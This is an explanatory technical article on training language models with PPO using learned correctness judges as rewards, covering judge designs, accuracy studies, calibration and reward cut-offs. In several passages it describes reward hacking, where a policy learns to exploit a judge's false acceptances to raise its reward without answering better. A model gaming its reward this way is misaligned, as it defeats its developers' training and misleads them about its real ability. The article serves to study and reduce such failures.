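# Learned correctness judges as rewards for training language models with PPO

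## What is a learned correctness judge, and why train on its verdicts?

A learned correctness judge is a model that reads a question, a language model's answer and a stored reference answer, and outputs a verdict on whether the answer is correct, often as a probability. Many papers call it a verifier. Researchers use these judges to grade models on tests. Developers also use them to train models by reinforcement learning, in which a language model writes attempts at a task, each attempt gets a numerical score, and training makes the kinds of attempt that score well more likely. Grading errors in training therefore change the model, rather than just spoiling one test measurement.

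### Learning from a score

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over answers to a given prompt. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a distribution a policy, and they usually call the model being trained the policy too.

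Training repeats a short loop. The training program takes a prompt and samples one or several answers from the policy, the model being trained. A reward function assigns each answer a number. An update then changes the model's weights so that the tokens of answers that scored better than expected become more probable and the tokens of answers that scored worse become less probable. The loop then repeats with the updated model, often for hundreds of rounds. The aim is to maximise the average reward E[r(x, y)], where x is the prompt and y is an answer sampled from the policy π. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017, is one method for the update step.

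Unlike plain imitation, reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone to write out model solutions. It needs only a question and its final answer, and the policy works out how to get from one to the other. Without model solutions, though, the policy learns what is correct only through the reward. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026), a preprint from the company FuturixAI, starts from this limit: reinforcement learning can teach a model only what its reward can detect.

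The simplest reward comes from a rule-based checker, a program that accepts an answer if hand-written rules match it to the reference answer, for instance by deleting stray spaces and treating 1/2 and 0.5 as equal. The checker takes very little compute and always gives the same verdict on the same answer. But it needs a reference answer and rules that cover the ways a model might phrase its answer.

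Essays and advice have no reference answer, so developers have long relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback for these tasks. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. In the usual form, called the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model gives every answer a score s, and the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is σ(s_A − s_B), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score for one prompt would not change it. As Agnihotri and Kapoor point out, the scores therefore have meaning only within a single prompt. A high score also doesn't mean the answer is right, because people can prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one, and a reward model that fits their choices well will reproduce that preference.

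A correctness judge keeps the checker's reference answer but replaces the rules with a learned reader. Its task is narrow: given the question, the answer and the reference answer, is the answer correct? Its output is a number between 0 and 1, which it derives from the relative weight it gives to the possible verdicts. The judge does not have to be able to solve the problem. It has to recognise that two expressions mean the same thing, which is usually much easier. (Some judges work without a reference answer, including the one that Agnihotri and Kapoor built. They face the harder job, since they have to assess the solution itself.)

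### One drug, two names

Suppose a medical training set includes the question "Which over-the-counter drug for pain and fever can cause liver failure in overdose and has N-acetylcysteine as its antidote?" The reference answer is "acetaminophen", and the policy answers "paracetamol".

Acetaminophen and paracetamol are the American and British names for the same drug, so a policy that answers with one name when the reference answer uses the other is correct. A checker that compares the two strings will still reject the answer. This is a false negative, a correct answer that a checker or judge rejects. If the policy had answered "ibuprofen" and a judge had accepted it, that wrong answer would have been a false positive.

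Two ratios describe how often each error happens. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that are accepted. Suppose that of ten sampled answers to the question, four are "acetaminophen", three are "paracetamol", two are "ibuprofen" and one is "aspirin". Seven of the ten are correct. The string checker accepts only the four "acetaminophen" answers, so its precision is 100% (4 out of 4) and its recall is 57% (4 out of 7). A lenient judge that accepts all seven correct answers and also "aspirin" has a precision of 87.5% (7 out of 8) and a recall of 100%. The judge makes one error in ten and the checker makes three, so the judge is more accurate, but it is not necessarily the better reward.

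This is because the two errors do different damage in training. After a false negative, "paracetamol" earns the reward of a wrong answer, and the update makes it less likely. The harm is slight here because some samples use the American name and the policy can learn to use it. The harm is greater if no sample matches the reference wording, because every answer then scores zero and the rewards don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A false positive makes a wrong answer more likely, and the damage can compound. Once the policy has found a kind of wrong answer that the judge accepts, each update makes it produce more answers of that kind. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the policy raises its reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of answering better.

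### How often rules get it wrong

In *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) built a medical reasoning model, starting with 192,000 multiple-choice exam questions. They removed the short ones, the ambiguous ones and those that three small language models all answered correctly, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite the rest as open questions with a single reference answer each. That left about 40,000. Without options, a model can't guess among a few letters, but it can phrase a correct answer in many ways, and many drugs and diseases have several names. Chen and colleagues therefore considered exact matching impractical, and prompted GPT-4o to compare each answer with the reference and return true or false.

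Both stages of training used the judge. In the first stage, GPT-4o wrote chains of reasoning and revised them until the judge accepted the final answer, and the accepted chains became examples for the new model to imitate. In the second stage, the new model trained with PPO, and the judge's verdicts set its reward. Chen and colleagues then checked 200 verdicts by hand. The GPT-4o judge was right 96.5% of the time in the first stage and 94.5% in the second. Exact matching, here a pattern search for the reference answer anywhere in the response, was right 70.5% and 74.5% of the time.

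Percentages that end in half a point imply 200 cases per stage, so the judge gave 7 and 11 wrong verdicts and exact matching gave 59 and 51. With samples of this size, chance alone can move the judge's figures by about three points and those of exact matching by about six. The gap of twenty points or more between the two methods is far outside that range, while the judge's two-point drop between stages is well within it. Accuracy doesn't distinguish between rejecting a correct answer and accepting a wrong one, and a pattern search can do both. A search for "acetaminophen" rejects "paracetamol", and it accepts a response that mentions acetaminophen only to rule it out.

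Calling GPT-4o, a large commercial model, for every sampled answer is expensive, so Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned a much smaller judge, with 8 billion parameters, on 20,000 scored examples. It was right more than 90% of the time, still far more often than exact matching.

Mathematics should suit rules better, since its answers are short and its notation is fairly standard. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular checkers on it. They sampled 1,000 problems from each of four mathematical training sets, collected answers from several models, and had GPT-4o label each answer correct or incorrect. They ran the checkers on the answers of one strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and repeated the test on a set of general science questions, including physics and finance. The table gives the share of correct answers that each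 checker accepted.

| Checker | Math | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Hugging Face | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

Precision in mathematics was above 99% almost throughout, so an answer that passes the rules is nearly always right. The lowest figure was 98.8%, for the Hugging Face checker on Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the four sets for all three checkers. The rules' main weakness is recall, which Huang and colleagues put at 86% on average in mathematics, meaning that the checker rejects about one correct answer in seven. That figure matches the Verl checker, the crudest of the three, which mostly compares strings. The other two can interpret LaTeX, the standard notation for formulas, and average 92% and 93% by the numbers in the table. Better rules therefore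 solve a good part of the problem, at least in mathematics.

The remaining cases are harder to fix. In one rejected case, the reference answer was the symbol for the number of ways to choose 4 things from n, and the model wrote the same quantity as n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. In another, the reference was π/4 and the model answered 45°. These are equal if the question asks for an angle, but a checker that doesn't take the question as input can't determine whether it does. Programmers can add a rule for each such case once someone notices it.

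Rule-based checkers reject a larger share of correct answers from stronger models. The Hugging Face checker's recall averaged 92% on answers from two models that reason at length, and was clearly higher on answers from weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the strong models solving complicated problems that the weak models fail, because the rules misjudge correct answers to those problems. A checker that worked well at the start of a project can therefore reject more and more correct answers as the policy improves. Outside mathematics, every checker's recall falls below 60%, and two of the three reject more than half of the correct answers, as the last column of the table shows.

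This study scores the checkers against labels from GPT-4o, which is itself a learned judge, so the labels may contain errors. As a check, two people independently labelled 1,000 of the examples, and their agreement with GPT-4o was 0.93 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A one-point difference between two checkers means little with such labels, but the gaps in the science column are much too wide to be caused by labelling errors.

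Learned judges can do better on the same answers, but not all do. General-verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter judge trained specifically for the task, accepted between 96% and 98% of the correct answers in the four mathematical sets, and its precision never fell below 98%. A general reasoning model of the same size without such training accepted only 72% to 78%, far fewer than any checker except Verl's on its worst set. Huang and colleagues suggest that small models overthink easy cases. The case for using a learned judge therefore depends on the quality of the judge, and it is strongest where answers come in many forms.

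### What developers have said and done

DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model drew wide attention to this kind of training in January 2025, decided against learned rewards for reasoning tasks. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, its developers cited reward hacking and cost. A judge adds another large network that must process every sampled answer. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiments, which used a judge of about 26 billion parameters that writes no text, scoring 256 answers took 146 of the 340 seconds in a training step. Huang and colleagues kept the added training time to 25.7% by calling a small judge only for answers that the rules had already rejected. A rule-based checker avoids nearly all of this added computation, and its near-perfect precision gives a policy much less opportunity for reward hacking.

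DeepSeek has since changed its approach to some tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a later family of models, still describes rules and test cases as effective for tasks that are easy to verify. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek has replaced the older kind of reward model, which outputs a single score and needs a lot of human annotation, with what it calls a generative reward model, guided by rubrics (written lists of criteria for a good answer). The policy itself serves as this reward model, so the same network writes and evaluates answers, and reinforcement learning improves both abilities together. The report claims that this arrangement makes scoring highly robust with only a small set of human annotations. However, a policy that grades its own kind of work may miss the same errors it tends to make, and the claim of robustness does not resolve that concern.

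Other developers have taken a similar approach. The abstract of the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), which presents an open model with a trillion parameters, mentions a joint stage of reinforcement learning in real and synthetic environments. Agnihotri and Kapoor add that part of the reward in that stage comes from the model's own critiques, which compare pairs of answers against a rubric. They also describe the judge used for the larger model in *Kimi K3* (2026), which writes a rubric and then ranks candidate answers in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists GLM-5 and Qwen3 among the systems that use rubric-like criteria in their training or data, and warns that developers often only partly document these practices.

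These systems are similar to correctness judges but not quite examples of them. A rubric judge scores how well an answer meets a set of criteria, which suits a role-playing dialogue or a piece of advice. Judging an answer to the acetaminophen question takes no rubric, only knowledge of both names. DeepSeek also trained its V4 specialists with GRPO, an algorithm related to PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt. Leading developers are evidently willing to use a learned judge's scores as rewards, but their reports offer little evidence of how reliable those scores are. Scores are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are good. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, who are promoting a competing judge, neither DeepSeek nor the Kimi Team reports whether its judge's scores are calibrated, and the Kimi Team lists finer handling of calibrated uncertainty as future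 work.

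## How does a judge turn an answer and a reference into a probability?

Almost every correctness judge starts out as an ordinary language model. The model converts text into a list of numbers at each position, called a hidden state, and uses the last hidden state to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function turns these logits, which can be positive or negative, into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. A judge needs probabilities for only two outcomes, correct and incorrect, and designs differ mainly in how they get a score for each.

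### Two labels, or one score

The most direct design removes the layer that scores the next token and replaces it with a small layer that has two outputs. If z_c is the logit for "correct" and z_i the logit for "incorrect", the probability of correctness is

p = e^(z_c) / (e^(z_c) + e^(z_i))

Suppose the policy answers "paracetamol", the reference answer is "acetaminophen", and the judge's logits are 1.2 for "correct" and 1.6 for "incorrect". Then e^1.2 is about 3.32 and e^1.6 is about 4.95, so the probability of "correct" is 3.32/8.27, or about 0.40. Both names refer to the same drug, so the judge has given a correct answer a probability slightly below 0.5. Only the difference between the logits matters, so logits of 11.2 and 11.6 would also give 0.40.

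Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) use this design to train *ControlMed*, a medical language model with 8 billion parameters from the Korean telecoms company KT. In the last stage of training, which uses PPO, a separate judge takes the model's response and the reference answer and outputs the probability of the label "correct". The paper gives the softmax formula but does not disclose the judge's base model, size, training data, source of labels, loss or accuracy. Without an accuracy figure, nobody outside KT can tell how much error the reward contained. The paper also prints a prompt for a model that scores answers from 0 to 10, but that model filtered ControlMed's training data and played no part in the reward.

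FreedomIntelligence, the group behind HuatuoGPT-o1, has released a medical judge of the same type with 3 billion parameters, along with the code to run it. The code puts the response and the reference answer into a fixed template with an instruction to compare them, runs the model once and applies softmax to its two logits. The included example compares "The answer is 25 percentage" with "25%". A sample PPO script from the group loads this judge as the reward model. The judge fits the description in *ControlMed*, but Lee and colleagues don't say whether they used it.

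A judge can also output a single score s and convert it to a probability with the sigmoid function, p = σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). This is equivalent to using two logits, because dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by e^(z_c) gives σ(z_c − z_i). The two logits above correspond to a single score of −0.4, and σ(−0.4) is again about 0.40. A score of 0 means a 50% chance that the answer is correct, whereas a preference reward model's score has no fixed zero point.

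### Reading the probability of a verdict token

Another option is to keep the language model whole, ask it for a one-token verdict and read off how likely each verdict was. Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, built a judge with 7 billion parameters, RM-7B, on this principle. If x is the question, a the reference answer and y_T the last line of the policy's response, then

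p = π(1 | x, a, y_T) / (π(0 | x, a, y_T) + π(1 | x, a, y_T))

where π stands for the judge's next-token probabilities. The division is there because a language model always spreads some probability over the rest of its vocabulary. If the token "1" gets 0.36, the token "0" gets 0.54 and all other tokens share the remaining 0.10, then p is 0.36/0.90, or 0.40.

In terms of logits, the formula reduces to the two-label softmax because the total over the vocabulary cancels out. A verdict-token judge is therefore a two-label classifier whose outputs correspond to two tokens already in the model's vocabulary, so it can work with only a prompt, before any special training.

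The division removes information about how much total probability the two verdict tokens had. Values of 0.0036 and 0.0054 also give 0.40, but a model that puts 99% of its probability on other tokens is not following the instruction. Su and colleagues handle only the case where both probabilities are zero, by setting the reward to zero. The tokens also have to match the prompt. The prompt in their appendix asks for YES or NO, while their formulas use 1 and 0, so a program that used that prompt but read the probabilities of 1 and 0 would divide one tiny number by another.

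Su and colleagues call RM-7B a generative verifier because it generates a token. It writes no reasoning, however, so in the terms used here it is a classifier judge. The same goes for xVerify, a family of language models that Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, fine-tuned to give a verdict directly. (Their lead author is a different Chen from the one behind HuatuoGPT-o1.)

### Judges that reason first

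A generative judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Huang and colleagues give an example using the pair that a rule-based checker failed on, a reference answer of π/4 and a response of 45°. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B multiplied 45 by π/180, got π/4 and accepted the answer. A generative judge can do this conversion in steps, while a classifier judge has to do it in a single pass through its layers. General-verifier, which did well on the mathematical sets described earlier, also reasons before its verdict.

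It is harder to say what the probability is in this design. The judge first samples a reasoning text t, and the probability of the verdict "1" then depends on t. The probability for the answer as a whole is an average over every text the judge could have written:

p = Σ_t π(t | x, a, y) · π(1 | x, a, y, t)

The exact probability is a sum over every text the judge could write before its verdict. No program can compute that sum, so in practice the program uses one text or samples several and averages the results. A single text usually gives a value close to 0 or 1, because a text that ends by declaring the answer's angle equal to the reference's leaves little doubt about the next token. A judge may therefore accept the same answer in 40% of runs and reject it in 60%, with near certainty each time. Averaging ten samples would give a rough estimate of the 0.40, but would take ten times as much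 compute as using one.

Sampling even one written judgment takes about as much compute as producing the policy's answer, according to *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for judges that use reference answers. Su and colleagues doubt that a judge needs to reason to compare a short final answer with a short reference answer, but they leave the question open. They tried using reinforcement learning to get their judge to write more, but this worked less well than fine-tuning it on verdicts.

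### What goes into the judge's input

All the judges in the table read the reference answer, but they differ in what else they read.

| Judge | Question included? | Part of the response | Form of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreedomIntelligence's 3B judge | No | Response as supplied | Two-label softmax |
| ControlMed's judge | Not mentioned | Response | Two-label softmax |
| RM-7B | Yes | Last line | Probabilities of verdict tokens |
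| xVerify | Yes | Whole response | Direct verdict |
| General-verifier, as Huang and colleagues ran it | Yes | Extracted final answer | Reasoning, then verdict |

A judge can match "paracetamol" to "acetaminophen" without seeing the question, but it needs the question in other cases, such as deciding whether 45° matches π/4. If the reference answer to a multiple-choice question is "B" and the response names a drug, the judge needs the list of options to compare them. But a longer input can distract a weak judge. To reduce overthinking, Huang and colleagues left out the question when they tested models that had not been trained as judges.

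Giving the judge only the last line of the response keeps the input short and means the judge doesn't have to find the answer in pages of reasoning, but it also adds a source of false negatives. RM-7B's prompt tells the judge to reject anything unclear or incomplete, so a response that names the right drug and then adds a remark about dosage on a new line may receive no reward. Training will push the policy towards putting its answer last, which is fairly harmless, but until then the reward depends partly on where the answer appears.

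xVerify takes the whole response and so has to find the final answer as well as compare it. Chen and colleagues define the task in two steps. An extraction function first scores every candidate answer in the response and keeps the one that best fits the question. An equivalence function then compares that candidate with the reference answer, and it returns 1 only if the mathematical, verbal and symbolic parts all match. For mathematics this means repairing small syntax errors, unifying the notation, simplifying the algebra and reconciling units. These functions specify the verdict the judge should reach. xVerify itself is a single fine-tuned model that learns the mapping from labelled examples, without a separate program for each step. Its training covers answers that change partway through, which matters because reasoning models often propose one answer and then drop it for another. The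 drawback is that a whole response gives the policy more text with which to sway the verdict.

The reference answer is the most valuable part of the judge's input. Yan and colleagues tested twelve language models as judges with and without it, and eleven lost between 5.6 and 19 percentage points of accuracy when it was missing. Qwen3-32B, the best of the twelve, fell from 95.8% to 78.9%. The twelfth model, which has 1 billion parameters, scored about 44% either way, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

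### Training on labelled verdicts

To train a judge, developers collect examples that each consist of an input and a label c, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The usual loss is cross-entropy:

L = −[c log p + (1 − c) log(1 − p)]

The judge that gave "paracetamol" a probability of 0.40 has a loss of −log 0.40, or about 0.92 with natural logarithms, because the answer is correct. Had the answer been wrong, the loss would have been −log 0.60, or about 0.51. Confident mistakes give much larger losses. For example, a probability of 0.01 for a correct answer gives a loss of 4.6. The slope of the loss with respect to the score s is p − c, so training adjusts the score in proportion to the error. Here it pushes the score up with a strength of 0.60, compared with only 0.01 for a judge that already gave this answer 0.99.

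Cross-entropy is also the reason the output can be treated as a probability. Suppose the judge can't tell a group of training examples apart, and a share q of them are labeled correct. If it outputs p for each one, the average loss over the group is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is lowest when p equals q. A judge that fits its training data well will therefore output 0.40 for the kind of answer that is labeled correct 40% of the time. This reasoning applies only to answers that resemble the training data, and p estimates the frequency of the label. If another model supplied the labels, p estimates the chance that the other model would accept the answer, rightly or wrongly.

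Another model nearly always supplies most of the labels, because people are slow and expensive. For xVerify, Chen and colleagues collected 191,600 responses from 19 language models on 24 sets of questions and selected their data from this pool. GPT-4o labelled every selected example twice, with two different prompts. People checked every example in the test sets, but in the training set they checked only the harder mathematical problems and the cases where GPT-4o's two labels disagreed.

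Chen and colleagues also varied the training data by renumbering multiple-choice options, adding irrelevant ones, rewriting mathematical answers in three to five equivalent forms, and rephrasing the sentence that states the final answer in more than a thousand ways. This expanded the training set from 36,941 to 43,204 examples, on which they trained 14 judges with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. This variation should keep a judge from associating correct answers with a particular wording.

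Su and colleagues trained their judge, RM-7B, without human labels. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter policy by reinforcement learning on 40,000 exam questions, sampling four answers per question. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model about ten times the size, judged each answer. They then fine-tuned the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all 160,000 verdicts to produce RM-7B. Training a small model to imitate a large one is called distillation. The main experiments excluded the 40,000 questions so that RM-7B would not judge answers to questions from its own training.

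Answers sampled during reinforcement learning suit this purpose because they resemble the answers the judge will score later. A fixed model makes the same sorts of mistake throughout, while a policy in training starts with many wrong and badly formatted answers and improves, so the judge trains on examples from every stage. Su and colleagues suggest that this may make the judge more robust, although they don't compare it with a judge trained on a fixed model's answers.

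One result in their appendix suggests that the benefit may not carry over to a different policy. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics, hard rewards from RM-7B and from its 72-billion-parameter teacher led to similar accuracy, 63.0% and 61.6%. With DeepSeek-Math-7B as the policy, accuracy was 49.7% with the teacher's verdicts and only 23.1% with RM-7B's. One plausible explanation is that RM-7B had learned from a Qwen model's answers and was less reliable on unfamiliar answers from another model family. A single pair of runs can't confirm this, but it's worth checking a ready-made judge on answers from your own policy before training with it.

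A judge for a single field may need less data. For example, Chen and colleagues trained HuatuoGPT-o1's smaller judge on 20,000 scored examples.

Generative judges need examples of reasoning as well as verdicts, because their loss covers every token they write. Huang and colleagues made these examples by rejection fine-tuning. They sampled eight answers to each of 1,000 mathematical questions and had GPT-4o label them. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model then wrote eight judgements for each answer. They discarded duplicates and judgements that disagreed with GPT-4o, then fine-tuned the model on the remaining judgements, about 20,000 in all. Judgements are filtered only by their verdict, so faulty reasoning that reaches the right verdict stays in the training data.

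### How accurate are judges on fixed test sets?

VerifyBench is the most systematic of these tests. Yan and colleagues gathered questions from 41 sources and sorted them by whether the answer was a number, a mathematical expression, a multiple-choice option or free text. They collected responses from 22 models. At least two people labelled each response, and a third settled any disagreement. The final set has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect response, so a judge that accepts everything scores 50%.

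The harder split, VerifyBench-Hard, began with about 1.45 million generated responses, which five strong judges evaluated. People then labeled a sample of the responses on which the judges divided three to two, and the final split contains 1,000 responses. The table shows the accuracy of several general models that were prompted to act as judges but not trained for it.

| Judge | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
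|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 71.8% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 51.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 33.9% |

Good models have nearly solved the standard test. Scores don't depend only on size, since Qwen3-4B beats Llama-3.2-3B by 31 points with only slightly more parameters. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the best judges available now.

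The hard split is useful for finding which cases judges find difficult, but its low scores are a poor guide to how often a judge will be wrong in training, where most answers are much easier to judge. When five judges split three to two, at most three can be right, so selecting such cases limits the average accuracy of those five to about 60%. Their actual average on the final set is 60.6%. The hard split is also unbalanced, with 709 incorrect responses out of 1,000, so a judge that rejected everything would score 70.9%, less than two points below GPT-4o.

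Yan and colleagues attribute the skew towards incorrect responses to larger models' tendency to accept wrong answers, which is more dangerous in a reward than rejecting correct ones. On the standard test, judges also have trouble with answers that contain several values, and often reject a correct list because its order differs from the reference answer's. GPT-4o's accuracy is 94.8% on numerical answers overall, 87.1% on those with several values, and 78.1% on equations. Judges in general also tend to reject expressions that the policy hasn't simplified.

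The Hugging Face rule-based checker scores 45.9% on VerifyBench, worse than if it rejected everything, and only 8.6% on free-text answers. A checker can't do that badly on a balanced set just by being too strict, so the scoring probably counts an answer as an error when the checker fails to parse it. The free-text score confirms that rules for mathematics don't work on ordinary prose, but it isn't directly comparable with the other accuracies.

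Other studies measure how far a judge agrees with people. Raw agreement can flatter a judge, because two raters who both reject most answers will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, the measure that Huang and colleagues used to check GPT-4o's labels, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a judge and a person agree on 93% of answers and each accepts 30% of them. By chance they would both accept 9% and both reject 49%, so p_e is 0.58 and κ is 0.35/0.42, or 0.83. By a common convention, anything above 0.81 counts as almost perfect agreement.

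Su and colleagues found values close to this example when they compared two large judges with human labels on 500 answers. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, RM-7B's teacher, agreed with the labels 92.9% of the time and GPT-4o 93.2% (κ = 0.83 for both). The teacher's agreement was 89.1% (κ = 0.73) in the applied sciences, which include medicine and pharmacy, and 94.2% (κ = 0.87) in science and engineering. This gap could be chance, since the sample had only 98 applied-science answers, but if it is real it should worry anyone training a medical model. The reference answers for these exam questions were short, about four words on average. Su and colleagues assess RM-7B itself only by how well policies do after training on its rewards. They don't report its agreement with people, which may be lower than its teacher's.

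Chen and colleagues report that xVerify judges of every size scored above 95% on both accuracy and F1, which combines precision and recall. They report this for their main test set and for a second set with question sources absent from the training data. Huang and colleagues made a harder test by keeping only the mathematical answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B that the Hugging Face checker had not accepted, which removed the easy matches. The precision of random guessing implies that only about one in six of the remaining answers was correct. The table gives averages over four sets of problems.

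| Judge | Trained as a judge? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | No | 66% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 84% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | No | 79% | 59% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B (Huang and colleagues' own) | Yes | 73% | 62% |
| xVerify-0.5B | Yes | 79% | 62% |
| xVerify-3B | Yes | 90% | 78% |
| General-verifier (1.5B) | Yes | 90% | 86% |

Training seems to matter more than size here. General-verifier recovers 86% of the correct answers that the rules missed, while an untrained model more than four times as large recovers 51%. Part of that gap may come from the prompts, because the trained judges received the question and the untrained ones did not.

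A precision of 90% means that one in ten of the answers the judge accepts is wrong. These errors are a small share of all accepted answers when a rule-based checker handles the easy cases first. On Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the four sets, adding general-verifier after the Hugging Face checker raised recall from 87.7% to 97.6% and lowered precision only from 98.8% to 98.0%. But these answers came from a model that had never been trained against the judge, so the figures don't include the effect of reward hacking.

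## How is the judge's probability turned into a reward?

PPO needs a single number as the reward for each answer, and the judge gives a probability p that the answer is correct. The rule that converts p into a reward r determines what the policy learns to maximise. Some developers use a hard reward, which takes a few fixed values such as 0 and 1, while others use a soft reward, which is p itself.

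### The rules in use

To train ControlMed, Lee and colleagues combine a cut-off with a condition on the form of the response:

r = 1 if p > 0.4 and the response is valid; r = 0 otherwise

A response receives the reward only if it follows a fixed output pattern, however high the judge's score. This requirement is called a format condition. In particular, if the prompt contains the marker that asks for reasoning, the response must include reasoning.

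For HuatuoGPT-o1, Chen and colleagues use three values:

r = 1 if the judge accepts the answer; r = 0.1 if the judge rejects it; r = 0 if the response has no reasoning before the answer

The total reward also includes a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the starting model. *ClinicalGPT-R1* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same three values, also with PPO, to train a model that diagnoses diseases from clinical records. They state explicitly that the rule penalises a diagnosis without reasoning, even if it is correct.

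The three-value rule takes a yes-or-no verdict. If the judge is a classifier that outputs a probability p, the program needs to apply a cut-off to p, even though the formula doesn't show one.

Su and colleagues compare two ways to compute the reward r from p, the judge's probability that the response is correct. For the hard reward, the program samples one verdict token from the judge, so r is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. For the soft reward, r = p. Neither reward has a cut-off or a format condition.

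Huang and colleagues put a rule-based checker in front of the judge:

r = 1 if the rules accept the answer; otherwise r = the judge's verdict, 0 or 1

This hybrid checker calls the judge only for answers that the rules reject.

### Five answers under each rule

Take the question about the pain and fever drug again, with "acetaminophen" as the reference answer. Suppose the policy writes five responses:

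- "acetaminophen", with reasoning, which the judge scores 0.97;
- "acetaminophen" again, with reasoning, which the judge scores only 0.35, the kind of mistake a weak judge can make on an easy match;
- "paracetamol", with reasoning, at 0.40;
- "Tylenol", an American brand name for the drug, with no reasoning, at 0.88;
- "aspirin", with reasoning, at 0.45.

Only "aspirin" is wrong. The table gives the reward for each response. For HuatuoGPT-o1's rule and the hybrid checker, we assume that the judge accepts responses it scores above 0.5.

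| Rule | acetaminophen (0.97) | acetaminophen (0.35) | paracetamol (0.40) | Tylenol, no reasoning (0.88) | aspirin (0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlMed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cut-off of 0.5, no format condition | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Soft reward | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Hybrid checker | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

"Paracetamol" narrowly passes ControlMed's cut-off, which requires a probability above 0.4. The logits of 1.2 and 1.6 from the earlier example give 0.4013, which rounds to 0.40. If the logit for "correct" fell by 0.006, the hard reward would drop from 1 to 0, while the soft reward would fall by about 0.001.

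The judge also scores a wrong answer, "aspirin", above a correct one, "paracetamol". Any cut-off that accepts "paracetamol" therefore accepts "aspirin" too, and the soft reward is slightly higher for "aspirin". Changing the conversion can't fix this as long as a higher score never gives a lower reward. The hybrid checker does fix the other mistake, the low score for an exact match, because its rules accept that answer before it reaches the judge.

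### What a cut-off of 0.4 implies

A cut-off implies a view about which error is worse. Suppose the judge is calibrated, so that a share p of the answers it scores p are correct. Let C_FP be the cost of accepting a wrong answer and C_FN the cost of rejecting a correct one. Accepting an answer with score p has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C_FP, and rejecting it has an expected cost of p · C_FN. Accepting is cheaper when

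p > t, where t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Rearranging gives C_FP / C_FN = t / (1 − t). A cut-off of 0.5 weights the two errors equally. At 0.4 the ratio is 0.4/0.6, so under ControlMed's rule a false acceptance counts two thirds as much as a false rejection. A developer who considered a false acceptance twice as bad as a false rejection would set the cut-off at 0.67, and one who considered it four times as bad would set it at 0.8.

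Lee and colleagues give no reason for the 0.4 cut-off and report no test of other values. It isn't a shared convention either, since the example code FreedomIntelligence published with its medical judge accepts answers above 0.5. That code only shows how to score a single answer, so it doesn't establish which cut-off the group used in PPO training. A cut-off below 0.5 can make sense for a judge whose scores are too low, but Lee and colleagues don't report this problem with theirs.

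The choice may affect few answers. Su and colleagues counted the scores that their judge, RM-7B, gave to 3,000 answers during training on mathematics, and only 24 (0.8%) were between 0.4 and 0.5. ControlMed's judge may give more intermediate scores to medical answers, but Lee and colleagues don't publish its scores.

Is a false acceptance really the cheaper error? A wrong answer that earns a reward can spread through the policy, which suggests that it's the more expensive one. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of errors in checkers and judges, reach the same view, but the evidence needs some unpacking. They summarise a judge's errors by

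J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of correct answers rejected)

If the judge's errors are random except that their rate depends on whether the answer is correct, the average gap in reward between a correct and a wrong answer is J. The speed of learning is then proportional to J, so learning stops when J is zero and reverses when J is negative. In a code-generation study led by Rad, which Gupta and Joshi review, a policy trained on error-free rewards scored 20.8. At J = 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

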